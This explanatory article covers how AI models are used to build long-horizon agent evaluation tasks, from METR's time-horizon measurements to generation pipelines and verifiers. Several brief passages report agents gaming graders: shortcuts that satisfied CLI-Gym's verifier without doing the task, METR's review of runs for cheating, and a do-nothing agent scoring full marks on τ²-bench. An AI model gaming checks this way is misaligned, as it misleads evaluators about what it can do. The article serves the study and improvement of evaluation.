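# Using AI models to generate long-horizon evaluation tasks and environments

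## What a long-horizon evaluation task is, and why building them by hand falls behind

A long-horizon evaluation task would take a skilled person hours or days, and evaluators use it to test whether an AI system can do the work unaided. The systems tested are agents, language models that run commands or use tools over many steps, with the result of each step feeding into the next. Agents now write software, look for weaknesses in computer networks and run machine-learning experiments. AI companies, governments and outside evaluators want to know how much of this work an agent can finish alone, to judge both its usefulness and the risks of letting it act unsupervised.

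The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's experience illustrates how these tests work and why people who build them by hand have trouble keeping up with the models.

### The parts of a task

A task consists of an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier. Suppose a small online shop keeps its orders in an old database, and an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can move them to a new one. The instruction is the text the agent receives, which here tells it to transfer every order and switch the shop's website to the new database without losing anything. The environment is the software, files and services in which the agent works. Here it is a container (a sealed, resettable copy of a small computer system) holding the website, the old database and an empty installation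 of the new one. The reference solution is a stored script that performs the migration correctly. The agent never sees this script, but the evaluator runs it to show that the task is possible. The verifier is the program, or sometimes a model, that checks whether the agent has succeeded. It might count the orders in the new database, compare them with the originals and place a test order through the website.

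A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish. During a run, an ordinary program called the harness sends the model the instruction, then executes each command the model writes in the container and returns the output, until the model stops or reaches its time or text limit. The verifier then checks the state of the container.

If the shop's records are clean, an experienced engineer might need an hour. The same instruction may take a day if some old orders record prices in an unnamed second currency and a nightly invoicing job fails only after the switch, because the engineer meets each problem only after solving the one before it.

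That dependence is part of what METR means by a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates its measurements, excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

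### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long the agent works. In support of this measure, METR's accompanying post of the same title (2025) reported that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

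To measure how long a task takes people, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of 4, 6 and 9 hours give 6 hours. Where METR lacks reliable baselines, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for quality.

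METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for a task's human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At *t* = *h* the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve, at $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, and is always shorter. The half is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

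Two reanalyses tested how far METR's time horizon estimates can be trusted. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

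Other critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything of practical interest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human baseliners. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside AI companies, where agents reach 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-style horizons he extrapolates from a general capability index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some of that gap arises because METR records the time of generally skilled outsiders, and an expert who knows the codebase can be up to ten times faster. The rest is harder to explain away, and METR mostly doesn't try. Its page describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work and compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could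 do. The horizon is best read as a measure of self-contained technical work that a program can grade, which is also the kind of work that is easiest to turn into an automated test.

### Where METR's suite runs out

A fitted curve can locate the horizon only if the suite includes tasks near it and beyond it. In a logistic fit, a task's contribution to locating the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of success. This peaks when success and failure are equally likely. A task that the agent passes 98% of the time contributes less than a tenth as much as one that it passes half the time. As models improve, the short tasks contribute almost nothing, and the estimate comes to depend on the suite's long tasks.

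In January 2026, METR released its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added long tasks reduced the uncertainty for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But of the 31 long tasks, which matter most for evaluating the strongest models, METR had measured human times for only 5, one fewer than in the smaller suite. It relied on estimates for the other 26.

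The enlarged suite was soon "nearly saturated", as METR put it in its *February 2026 progress report*. That month METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few remained that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

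Modelling choices that had once mattered little also began to affect the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. On 8 May, when the task suite was 99 days old, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

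METR has since added longer tasks to its suite. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks of about a human working week. Both accounts are second-hand, so the week-long figure needs some caution. METR evidently can extend its suite, but it could not do so before the newest models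 arrived. For more than six months, its public chart had carried a warning over the range those models were entering.

### Why long tasks are slow to make

METR researchers have said publicly that their suite needs more long tasks and that money is only part of the obstacle. Baselining alone took several researcher-years for the two collections that supply most of METR's longer tasks, and the baselines are still incomplete. One of the researchers expects tasks to become exponentially harder to build and baseline as they get longer.

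Three successful baselines for a 40-hour task take three working weeks of skilled labour, not counting the time of people who gave up. If a participant then discovers that the instruction was ambiguous, the recorded times may be worthless and the work may have to start again.

Task builders often discover such faults. In preparing version 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, usually because a description was confusing, an agent could easily get the score without doing the work, or the scoring program had errors. Writing tasks by hand evidently doesn't prevent these faults. A longer task has more places where they can go unnoticed, and each full trial costs more.

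The same METR researcher also argues that validity falls as tasks get longer. Most jobs that take someone more than 16 hours are not self-contained. They involve colleagues, half-remembered decisions and changing goals. An author who wants a 100-hour task that fits in a container has to find one of the unusual 100-hour jobs that do fit, or cut much of what made the job long. On this view, the time horizon in its original form stops being worth maintaining beyond some task length. Even a large project may not leave room to measure better models. Models appear to have partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite that METR built with the research institute Epoch AI, while it was still under development.

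METR says that about a thousand evaluation runs should in theory take a day, but that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must review the runs that software or staff have flagged for possible cheating.

### The lag

Models keep improving during this preparation. The lag is how much their capability grows between the day builders fix the length of their tasks and the day the finished suite produces its first trustworthy result. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and preparation takes *B* months, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{B/D}$ before the suite is usable.

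Estimates of *D* have shortened. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Faisal gives The Information's figure for the November update as 3.6 months. Four months is a reasonable round number, though it depends partly on the task suite. On METR's older tasks, the post-2023 figure was 165 days for a largely overlapping set of models, and METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

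No comparable measurement of *B* exists. METR's suites appeared in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about ten months apart, but the gaps between releases don't measure how long the tasks took to build. For example, the 73 tasks that METR added in January came from an existing collection and had not passed quality checks in time for the first release.

Taking ten months as an illustration, with a doubling time of four, the horizon grows 5.7-fold during preparation. Builders who start when the best model stands at 16 hours will need tasks of about 90 hours merely to match the models of the day they finish, and longer ones to find those models' limits. Suppose they aim high, and their suite can locate horizons up to a ceiling *C* ten times the horizon *H* at which they began. Its useful life is then

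$$D \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{H}\right) - B$$

or 13.3 months less 10, a little over three. If preparation took two months instead, the same suite would serve for more than eleven.

Naam thinks the length of task that agents handle reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. He may well be right about everyday research work, but that does little to help someone maintaining an evaluation suite, because a suite of clean, automatically graded tasks saturates as fast as models improve on such tasks.

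Higher ceilings keep tests useful for longer, but they make tasks harder to build and less like real work. The other option is to shorten *B*, and the proposed way to do this is to have language models build the tasks. A model acting as generator writes the instruction, assembles the environment, produces the reference solution and codes the verifier, while people choose the starting material and check the output. Because the models that outgrow the tests are also capable programmers, the supply of tasks might grow along with the ability they need to measure.

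Early evidence on how much of this work can safely be handed to models is discouraging. The November update included an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to a second-hand account by Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Deciding what is worth measuring takes more judgment than writing one task to a fixed specification, so the result does not settle whether models can do the narrower job. Generated tasks may be broken, solvable by a shortcut, or shallow despite looking long, and they may all resemble one another. When models both write and take the tests, the results may reflect the questions models tend to generate rather than what people need to know.

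## Choosing what the model builds from

The builders of a suite have to decide what claim its scores will support before they choose source material. To claim that agents can finish software projects that take an engineer a month, they need tasks with human completion times and a verifier that accepts only finished work. To claim that one office assistant is better than another, they don't need human times, but they do need many ordinary tasks on which the two products differ. The hardest claim to support is that an agent cannot yet do something dangerous, because a broken task and an incapable agent produce the same failure. For this claim, they need proof that each task can be completed.

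The claim limits what the generator can start from. Every task needs a ground truth, the facts that settle whether an answer is right. A model can invent these facts along with the rest of the task, or take them from something that already exists, such as a running application, a project's test suite, a solved equation or a finished program. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes a movement from synthesis around given tasks, through synthesis from real-world material, to synthesis from scratch. Each stage allows more flexibility, but a generator that uses nothing outside itself has no external check on its mistakes. Current pipelines take roughly six approaches, which differ mainly in where the right answer comes from.

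### Writing everything from a description

A builder can supply as little as one sentence. The *ClawEnvKit* pipeline (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" and returns finished environments. It is for "claw-like" agents, a family of open-source assistants such as OpenClaw that send mail, arrange meetings and edit files for a user.

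Three model-driven modules handle the request. The parser uses one model call to break it into actions (such as sending an email), objects the job requires (such as a recipient or a document), and constraints on how the agent may do the job. The generator then writes the instruction, the tools, the starting data and the scoring rules. The services behind the tools are mock-ups, such as a pretend mail server that holds a few invented messages in memory. If the library has no mock of a service the request needs, the generator writes one, tests it and asks the user to confirm it.

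The validator then makes three checks. The format check confirms that the scoring weights sum to one, that at least one safety rule exists and that no rule forbids an action the scoring requires. The coverage check confirms that every action, object and constraint from the parser appears in the task. The feasibility check uses a single model call to detect impossibilities, such as a request to fetch tomorrow's email. The pipeline retries a failing task up to three times and then discards it.

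During a run, the mock services log every call the agent makes. The score is

$$R = s\,(0.8\,c + 0.2\,r)$$

where *s* is 0 if the agent broke a safety rule and 1 otherwise, *c* is the weighted share of checks it passed, and *r* is the share of artificial service errors from which it recovered. The environment injects such errors into a quarter of all calls.

The log reliably records what the agent did, but only the generator specifies the expected behavior, and none of the validator's checks involves an agent attempting the task. Until some solver has shown that a task can be done, failing it is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks the ability.

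Li and colleagues used ClawEnvKit to generate 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, under eight cents each, and compared them with Claw-Eval, a hand-written suite of 104 tasks. They estimate that writing tasks by hand costs 13,800 times as much. They also estimate that a person takes two hours to write a task, so that ratio implies a wage of about $530 an hour. The true saving is probably much smaller, though still very large. A model acting as judge rated the generated tasks slightly clearer than the human ones (3.54 against 3.38) and more coherent (0.59 against 0.51). The paper explains that the coherence gap arose because the judge could read ClawEnvKit's scoring rules directly, while Claw-Eval's were inside grading code that it could not inspect.

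The agents' results are more worrying. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, averaged 54.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours, averaged 52.4%. The safety rule accounts for some of this, but the two were still within a point of each other on completion alone. All eight models recovered from every injected error, so a fifth of the scoring formula did not distinguish between them. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved the average from 53% to 69%, about as much as changing the model did. The suite may well be good for comparing assistants on routine chores, but it is poor at measuring how long a task an agent can manage. Nothing in the recipe makes a task long. The user asks for a difficulty level, and the generator interprets it.

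One weakness of this approach is that the data models invent is thin, but better raw material helps. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) presents WorkForge, a training pipeline that starts from workflows described by professionals, such as a teacher marking a unit test and explaining the common errors. An agent searches the web for real files that fit the workflow, and the pipeline then extracts facts that a program can check and writes the task and its verifier around them. In the paper's comparison of matched workspaces, the real ones held 5.4 times as many files as those a model had invented, and averaged 279 kilobytes against 21.5. The tasks still took agents only about 32 steps each.

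### Building around real applications

Mock services handle only the calls their authors thought of. Real software avoids this problem, but the evaluator then needs a way to find out what the agent did inside it. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may look right even when a formula underneath is wrong.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having an agent write the verifiers before any tasks exist. For each of 33 desktop applications, the agent lists everything a program can reliably read, including document contents, preferences, browsing history and metadata. It then chooses how to read each item, such as through a browser's debugging interface, an office suite's scripting interface, a settings database or the saved file itself. Finally, it writes small commands that report or check each item, and tests them against the live application until they work. This produces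 about 18 commands per application.

In the calibration round that follows, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and a separate model reads the record of each run and judges every criterion. If the program's result differs from the model's because the program is wrong, the pipeline repairs the program. It may not resolve the difference by changing the recorded run or the task's goal.

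The generator proposes tasks only at this point. It does not see the list of available checks, because it would then tend to propose only tasks that are easy to check. The pipeline discards goals that are too short, too linear or too hard to supply with plausible files. For each remaining goal, it finds a suitable check, or adds one if the result is readable but no existing command reads it. The finished suite has 1,000 tasks with an average of seven checks each.

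No model made up the application's state, but a model did choose which state counts as success, so the ground truth here is only partly external. If an instruction asks for a chart of quarterly sales and the checks require a particular cell range, an agent that draws a good chart from a summary table would fail.

The tasks are also short by METR's standards. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of them, averaging 19 steps at 16.5 seconds a step, or a little over five minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4% in about 11 minutes per run. The number of steps is a misleading measure of task length, because the weakest agent, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, averaged 74 steps, mostly from getting lost, and completed 5.7% of the tasks.

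Some work can't be checked with inspection commands, however good they become. A program can confirm that a slide has a title and three charts, but it can't determine from the file whether the presentation is persuasive. The approach also needs applications that run in a resettable sandbox, which excludes much commercial software because it depends on outside servers.

### Breaking something that works

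A third approach is to have the generator break a working system. Open-source projects come with unit tests, small programs that their developers wrote to check that each part works. The model starts with a project that passes all its tests and damages the system so that some of them fail. The task is to repair the damage, and the existing tests verify the repair.

*CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for faults in the surrounding system, such as missing libraries and bad configuration, rather than bugs in the code. The pipeline installs a project and confirms that its tests pass. A model then picks some of the tests and writes a plan for making them fail. It is shown summaries of earlier plans so that it doesn't repeat them. An agent carries out the plan by running commands and watching their effects. The pipeline records the damage as a build script and runs it on a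 fresh copy. If at least one test now fails, the task is valid, and a model writes a description of the problem from the failing tests and their error messages.

In one example, the agent overwrote the opening bytes of two shared libraries used by pandas, a data-analysis package. This broke the pandas import and some basic system commands, but a solver reading only the project's own code would find nothing wrong.

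The main strength of creating tasks by damaging a working system is that most of the ground truth comes from people who did not produce it for this purpose. The undamaged system also shows that a working state exists. Because breaking a system is easier than repairing it, a model can plausibly create a repair task that it would struggle to solve.

Lin and colleagues derived 1,655 tasks from 29 Python projects. On average, each task has 20 failing tests that the agent must make pass and 30 passing tests that it must not break. Generating the tasks took 2.3 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or about 1.4 million per task. By comparison, 93 volunteers wrote the 229 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems. Lin and colleagues then had strong models attempt the generated tasks and collected 417 successful runs. They discarded 126 of these,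 almost a third, because the problem was trivial or the agent had taken a shortcut that satisfied the verifier without doing the task. That rate is high for anyone who wants to use the unfiltered tasks as a test.

The tasks are also very short. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, timed Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on several public collections. On CLI-Gym it took a median of 1.9 minutes per run and succeeded on 69% of first attempts. A single act of sabotage usually leaves a single fault to find, and reinstalling the damaged component may be enough to fix it. The approach also cannot produce tasks that require building something new, or faults that the project's developers never thought to test for. Deliberate damage is also not representative of how systems fail. Real faults tend to come from upgrades, expired credentials and conflicts between reasonable settings, and asking a model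 to make tests fail does not particularly steer it towards faults like these.

### Joining tasks that an agent has already done

A generator can make longer tasks by stringing short ones together. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for general computer use. A model given a persona proposes a small task, and an execution agent carries it out on a real desktop while the system records what happens. The model then proposes another task that continues from where the agent stopped. After several rounds, a different model condenses the chain into one instruction.

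The method depends on giving the execution agent more information than the solver. The execution agent does one small job at a time as the chain grows, while the solver gets a single instruction covering all the jobs and has to work out what they are and their order. Xie and colleagues made more than 6,000 tasks this way at about $0.60 per recorded run. The success rate of the agents they tested fell from 18% at the lowest difficulty level to 4% at the sixth.

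Ground truth comes from the recorded run, in which an agent carried out the pieces one by one. That run is better evidence that the task is feasible than a model's opinion. But it limits the suite to pieces that the execution agent can do, and if the agent gets one piece wrong without anyone noticing, every later piece builds on the error.

Chaining also makes tasks look harder than they are in the sense that matters for a time horizon. If an agent completes each piece with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes a chain of *k* pieces with probability

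$$q^k$$

An agent that succeeds at each piece 95% of the time will complete a chain of twelve 54% of the time, even if no piece is difficult. The chain is therefore a useful measure of reliability. But if the twelfth piece does not depend on what the agent learned in the first eleven, the chain is a small version of METR's thousand one-hour mathematics problems. It involves a lot of work but has very little depth, which is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each needs the previous one's output.

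### Working backwards from a known answer

Two recent pipelines determine the correct answer before they create the task. Both are designed for training, but they handle ground truth more carefully than the other automated methods do.

Hu and colleagues begin with what they call a latent world, a complete and correct set of data that the agent never sees. In their running example, it is the books of a retail business. Coding agents write a program that generates every customer, product and transaction from a random seed, and the pipeline confirms that the records are consistent. The program also lists which records it will later spoil and how.

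Next, ordinary code lays out the stages of the job as a graph, in which an arrow from one stage to another means the second needs the first one's result. For the retail business, the agent must examine the sources, reconcile the transactions and tidy the product and customer lists, load the results, compute and check the totals, and package two summary files. The longest path through the graph determines how many stages must happen one after another.

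The pipeline then writes the clean data as the kinds of files a business would have, and reads them back to check that it can recover the original world exactly. Finally, it applies the planned damage: duplicates, missing records, renamed columns, and stale copies. Every operation is reversible, so the damaged files still contain enough information to work out the right answer. The agent has to recover the clean data, and the verifier compares the agent's output with the original.

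Because the instruction, data and verifier all derive from the same hidden world, this order of construction avoids a common fault of generated tasks, in which the three each look sensible but describe slightly different problems. It also lets builders make a task harder in two separate ways. They can enlarge the world, which adds records to read and join, or add stages to the longest path, which adds depth. A new seed produces a new task with no further model calls.

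Hu and colleagues produced 1,170 environments in seven domains. Gemini 3.6 Flash spent a median of 12.4 minutes on each run, about six times as long as on any earlier collection they timed, and passed 29% on the first attempt. They call these tasks long-horizon, which is true compared with other training collections. METR has observed that agents generally work several times faster than people, so 12 minutes might correspond to an hour or so of skilled human work, but this is only a guess. The tasks are still far shorter than those of 16 hours or more, the range where METR's suite no longer worked.

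The other pipeline, from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), hides an equation instead of data. It starts from standard mathematical models of decisions over time. In one, a shop manages its stock of several products, which have different demand and share one storeroom, and pays a fee for each order. The pipeline draws random values for these quantities and solves the problem with conventional software. A language model then wraps the problem in a story and a set of tools, with a real document in its prompt to suggest the setting. The agent sees prices and a forecast, but it has to use the tools to discover the demand, and each enquiry takes a turn it could have used to act.

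The score places the agent between a simple default strategy and the best possible one:

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Here *u* is what the agent earned, $u_0$ is what the default earns and $u^*$ is the optimum. If the default earns 400 and the optimum is 1,000, an agent that earns 850 scores 0.75. No model takes part in the grading. One awkwardness is that the optimum assumes full knowledge of the hidden values. An agent that has to find them out as it goes may be unable to reach 1 however well it plays, so a score of 0.75 could be close to the best achievable or well short of it.

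The 3,300 environments cost a few cents each. The solver has already supplied the answer, so the model that writes the tools doesn't need to be able to find it. Shen and colleagues report that their untrained 35-billion-parameter model could produce valid environments for itself to learn from. Models did much better when they were given the same problems with all the numbers in the prompt, so most of the difficulty lay in gathering information and acting on it over many turns.

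Neither pipeline can generate a task whose answer nobody could write down in advance. That rules out most research and design, and much debugging of unfamiliar systems. TEV's damaged data can always be recovered, but an analyst with real records often has to decide how to handle data that is permanently lost.

### Copying a program that already exists

MirrorCode, a suite by METR and Epoch AI, has the longest tasks of any of these projects, and people did far more of the work on it. Its authors and four other contributors supplied the target programs, and the team designed the rules and safeguards by hand. Models helped only with the test inputs. MirrorCode is included here because it shows what a finished artefact can supply that a generator cannot.

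The agent must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input and observe the output. It also has the program's documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The 25 targets include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. The agent passes only if its version reproduces the original's output exactly on every test.

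Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, some come from the original projects' test suites or real-world data, and others were generated with the help of language models. Nobody needs to check the answers in the model-written tests, because the model supplies only the input and the original program determines the correct output. A strange or pointless input wastes a little time but can't introduce a wrong answer. The suite holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent that only stored the visible answers in a table would fail.

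Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark's launch in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. Even failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what agents can do now.

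The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the project's home page, states that Opus 4.7 solved it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A footnote adds that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing one unusual case in a command for handling dates, so no model had solved gotree under the suite's own rule. Most users would happily accept the program, which shows how much a headline result can depend on the pass mark. The upper estimate of the human time is more than eight times the lower one, and nobody appears to have timed a person doing the work.

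The largest tasks are expensive to run. One attempt took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard has dropped the small programs and uses the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages with three attempts in each, for a total of 90 runs per model. If each run cost as much as gotree's, the total would be about $23,000. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and 7 days, so the 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit. The leaderboard and launch scores therefore measure different things, and a model that scored lower on the leaderboard than at launch would not necessarily have got worse.

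The partial saturation that METR noticed during development was another reason to drop the small programs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year before the launch would have scored about 30%. Although the suite's hardest tasks might take a person months, roughly the easiest third of the suite had stopped being useful for measurement before anyone outside could use it, so the measurement had to rely on the harder tasks.

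Using well-known programs has another drawback. The source code of most targets is public, so the models have probably seen it in training. This contamination could let an agent recall a program instead of working it out. Epoch AI screened the targets for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which is reassuring because recall alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Epoch AI does not claim to have ruled out that memory helped. It keeps three targets private and has released the other 22.

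A reference program also narrows what the suite can measure. The agent never has to decide what the software should do, because it can always find out by running the original. Designing the internal structure of a large program is still real engineering work, but the agent doesn't have to interpret a customer's vague request, weigh one feature against another or notice poor behavior in the original, since a correct solution reproduces even the original's bugs.

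### When a training collection becomes a test

CLI-Gym, WorkForge and both of the pipelines that work backwards are meant for training models. ClawEnvKit, OpenComputer and AgentSynth are meant for both training and evaluation, and MirrorCode is only for evaluation. Several things change when someone reports scores on one of the large training collections, even though the environments and verifiers already exist.

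Faulty tasks matter far more in evaluation than in training. A training run with a few thousand environments wastes some computing time if 2% of them are impossible. But if 5 of 30 long test tasks are impossible, no model can score above 83%, and readers will attribute the missing 17% to the models' limitations.

Training and evaluation also need tasks of different difficulty. In GRPO, a common training method, a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between the attempts. When every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, that is 66% for a task the model solves 5% of the time and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. Many training pipelines therefore discard tasks that the current model never solves. Evaluators need those tasks,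 provided someone can show they are solvable, because they will still be informative when the next model arrives.

Hu and colleagues keep such tasks usable by giving credit for partial progress. Because they know the correct data at every stage of the job, they can score an unfinished workspace as a weighted sum over stages, with no credit for a stage whose prerequisites are wrong. They add a quarter of that score to the reward for passing, so failed attempts that got to different points receive different rewards. Evaluators can also use the stage scores to see where agents stop, but they should be wary of reporting an average of them as the main result, because someone who needs the work done would care more about how many tasks were completed. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but completed 68.3% of the tasks.

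Models are meant to absorb a training collection, but once they have, it no longer works as a test. Fresh random seeds only partly solve this. Shen and colleagues trained a model on three of their mathematical families, and its mean score rose from 0.204 to 0.815 across a five-family diagnostic. It also improved on eight families it had never seen. This is an excellent result for training, but an evaluator using the same generator would find it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from general skill and how much from familiarity with the way these environments work. ClawEnvKit's environments are "contamination-free by construction" only in the sense that a newly generated task has never appeared anywhere. Models can still become familiar with the mock services and scoring patterns behind it.

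TEV's results hint at the size of this effect. Its tasks imitate the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark written by people. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on them matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on that part when each had five tries per task. On a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the training did not target, the same model improved a great deal over its starting point but scored close to much weaker models, ahead of GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model evidently learned some general skills, though part of its improvement on the exam was probably specific to the exam's style.

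A builder who wants to convert a training collection should therefore keep some seeds and whole task families private, have several unrelated models attempt every task, and manually inspect the tasks that none of them solve. If the scores are to support a claim about human working time, the builder must also time people on the tasks, which training never requires. Li, Jin and colleagues report in their survey that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that the evaluation of diversity, complexity and fidelity is under-researched. Trainers can tolerate that gap for a while because they can judge their environments by whether the trained model improves on someone else's test, but the people who write that test have no such check.

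| Approach | Source of the ground truth | Indication of length | Size | Purpose | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language description: ClawEnvKit | Rules written by the generator, applied to a log of the agent's calls | Set only by a requested difficulty level | 1,040 environments | Testing and training | Behaviour that the mock services lack |
| Real applications: OpenComputer | The application's state, though a model chooses which state counts | About 5 minutes per run for GPT-5.4 | 1,000 tasks | Testing and training | Quality that a program cannot read from the state |
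| Damage and repair: CLI-Gym | The project's own unit tests | Median 1.9 minutes for Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,655 tasks | Training | New work, and faults the tests miss |
| Chained tasks: AgentSynth | A recorded run of each piece | Grows with the number of pieces | Over 6,000 tasks | Testing and training | Pieces the execution agent cannot do |
| Known answer, hidden data: TEV | The complete data from before the damage | Median 12.4 minutes for Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,170 environments | Training | Problems with no answer fixed in advance |
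| Known answer, solved model: VHD-Play | The optimum found by a conventional solver | A set number of turns, which builders can raise | 3,300 environments | Training | Decisions that no solvable model describes |
| Existing program: MirrorCode | The original program's output | An estimated 2–17 weeks of human work for gotree, months for the hardest | 25 programs, chosen by people | Testing | Deciding what the software should do |

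## Writing the verifier, the program that grades a run

Even with a source of right answers, builders need a program that can grade work nobody has seen yet. A correct result may look quite unlike the reference solution, and a wrong one may closely resemble it. Passing a wrong result is a false accept, and failing a correct one is a false reject. Both errors become more likely as tasks get longer, because the verifier's author has more requirements to remember and more legitimate choices to foresee.

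### State checks, test suites and rubrics

The most direct verifier is a state check, which inspects what the agent left behind. State checks suit tasks that end in data, files or settings, such as the migration of the shop's orders, and they work the same way whether the agent took ten steps or ten thousand. They are also hard to fool, because if an agent claims to have cancelled a booking but hasn't, the booking will still be in the database. They are weak on tasks where the agent should change nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database untouched. An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of them.

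Test suites run the agent's product on many inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which makes them the natural choice for software. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 programming tasks graded this way. Each is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, with two to four hours allowed for each request. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then updates it through four later versions. The instruction comes from the language's specification and the verifier from its official test suites, so the two are unlikely to conflict. But a suite can only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. *The Verification Horizon*, by the group that develops Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), describes unit tests as cheap and fairly robust but covering "only a thin layer of intent".

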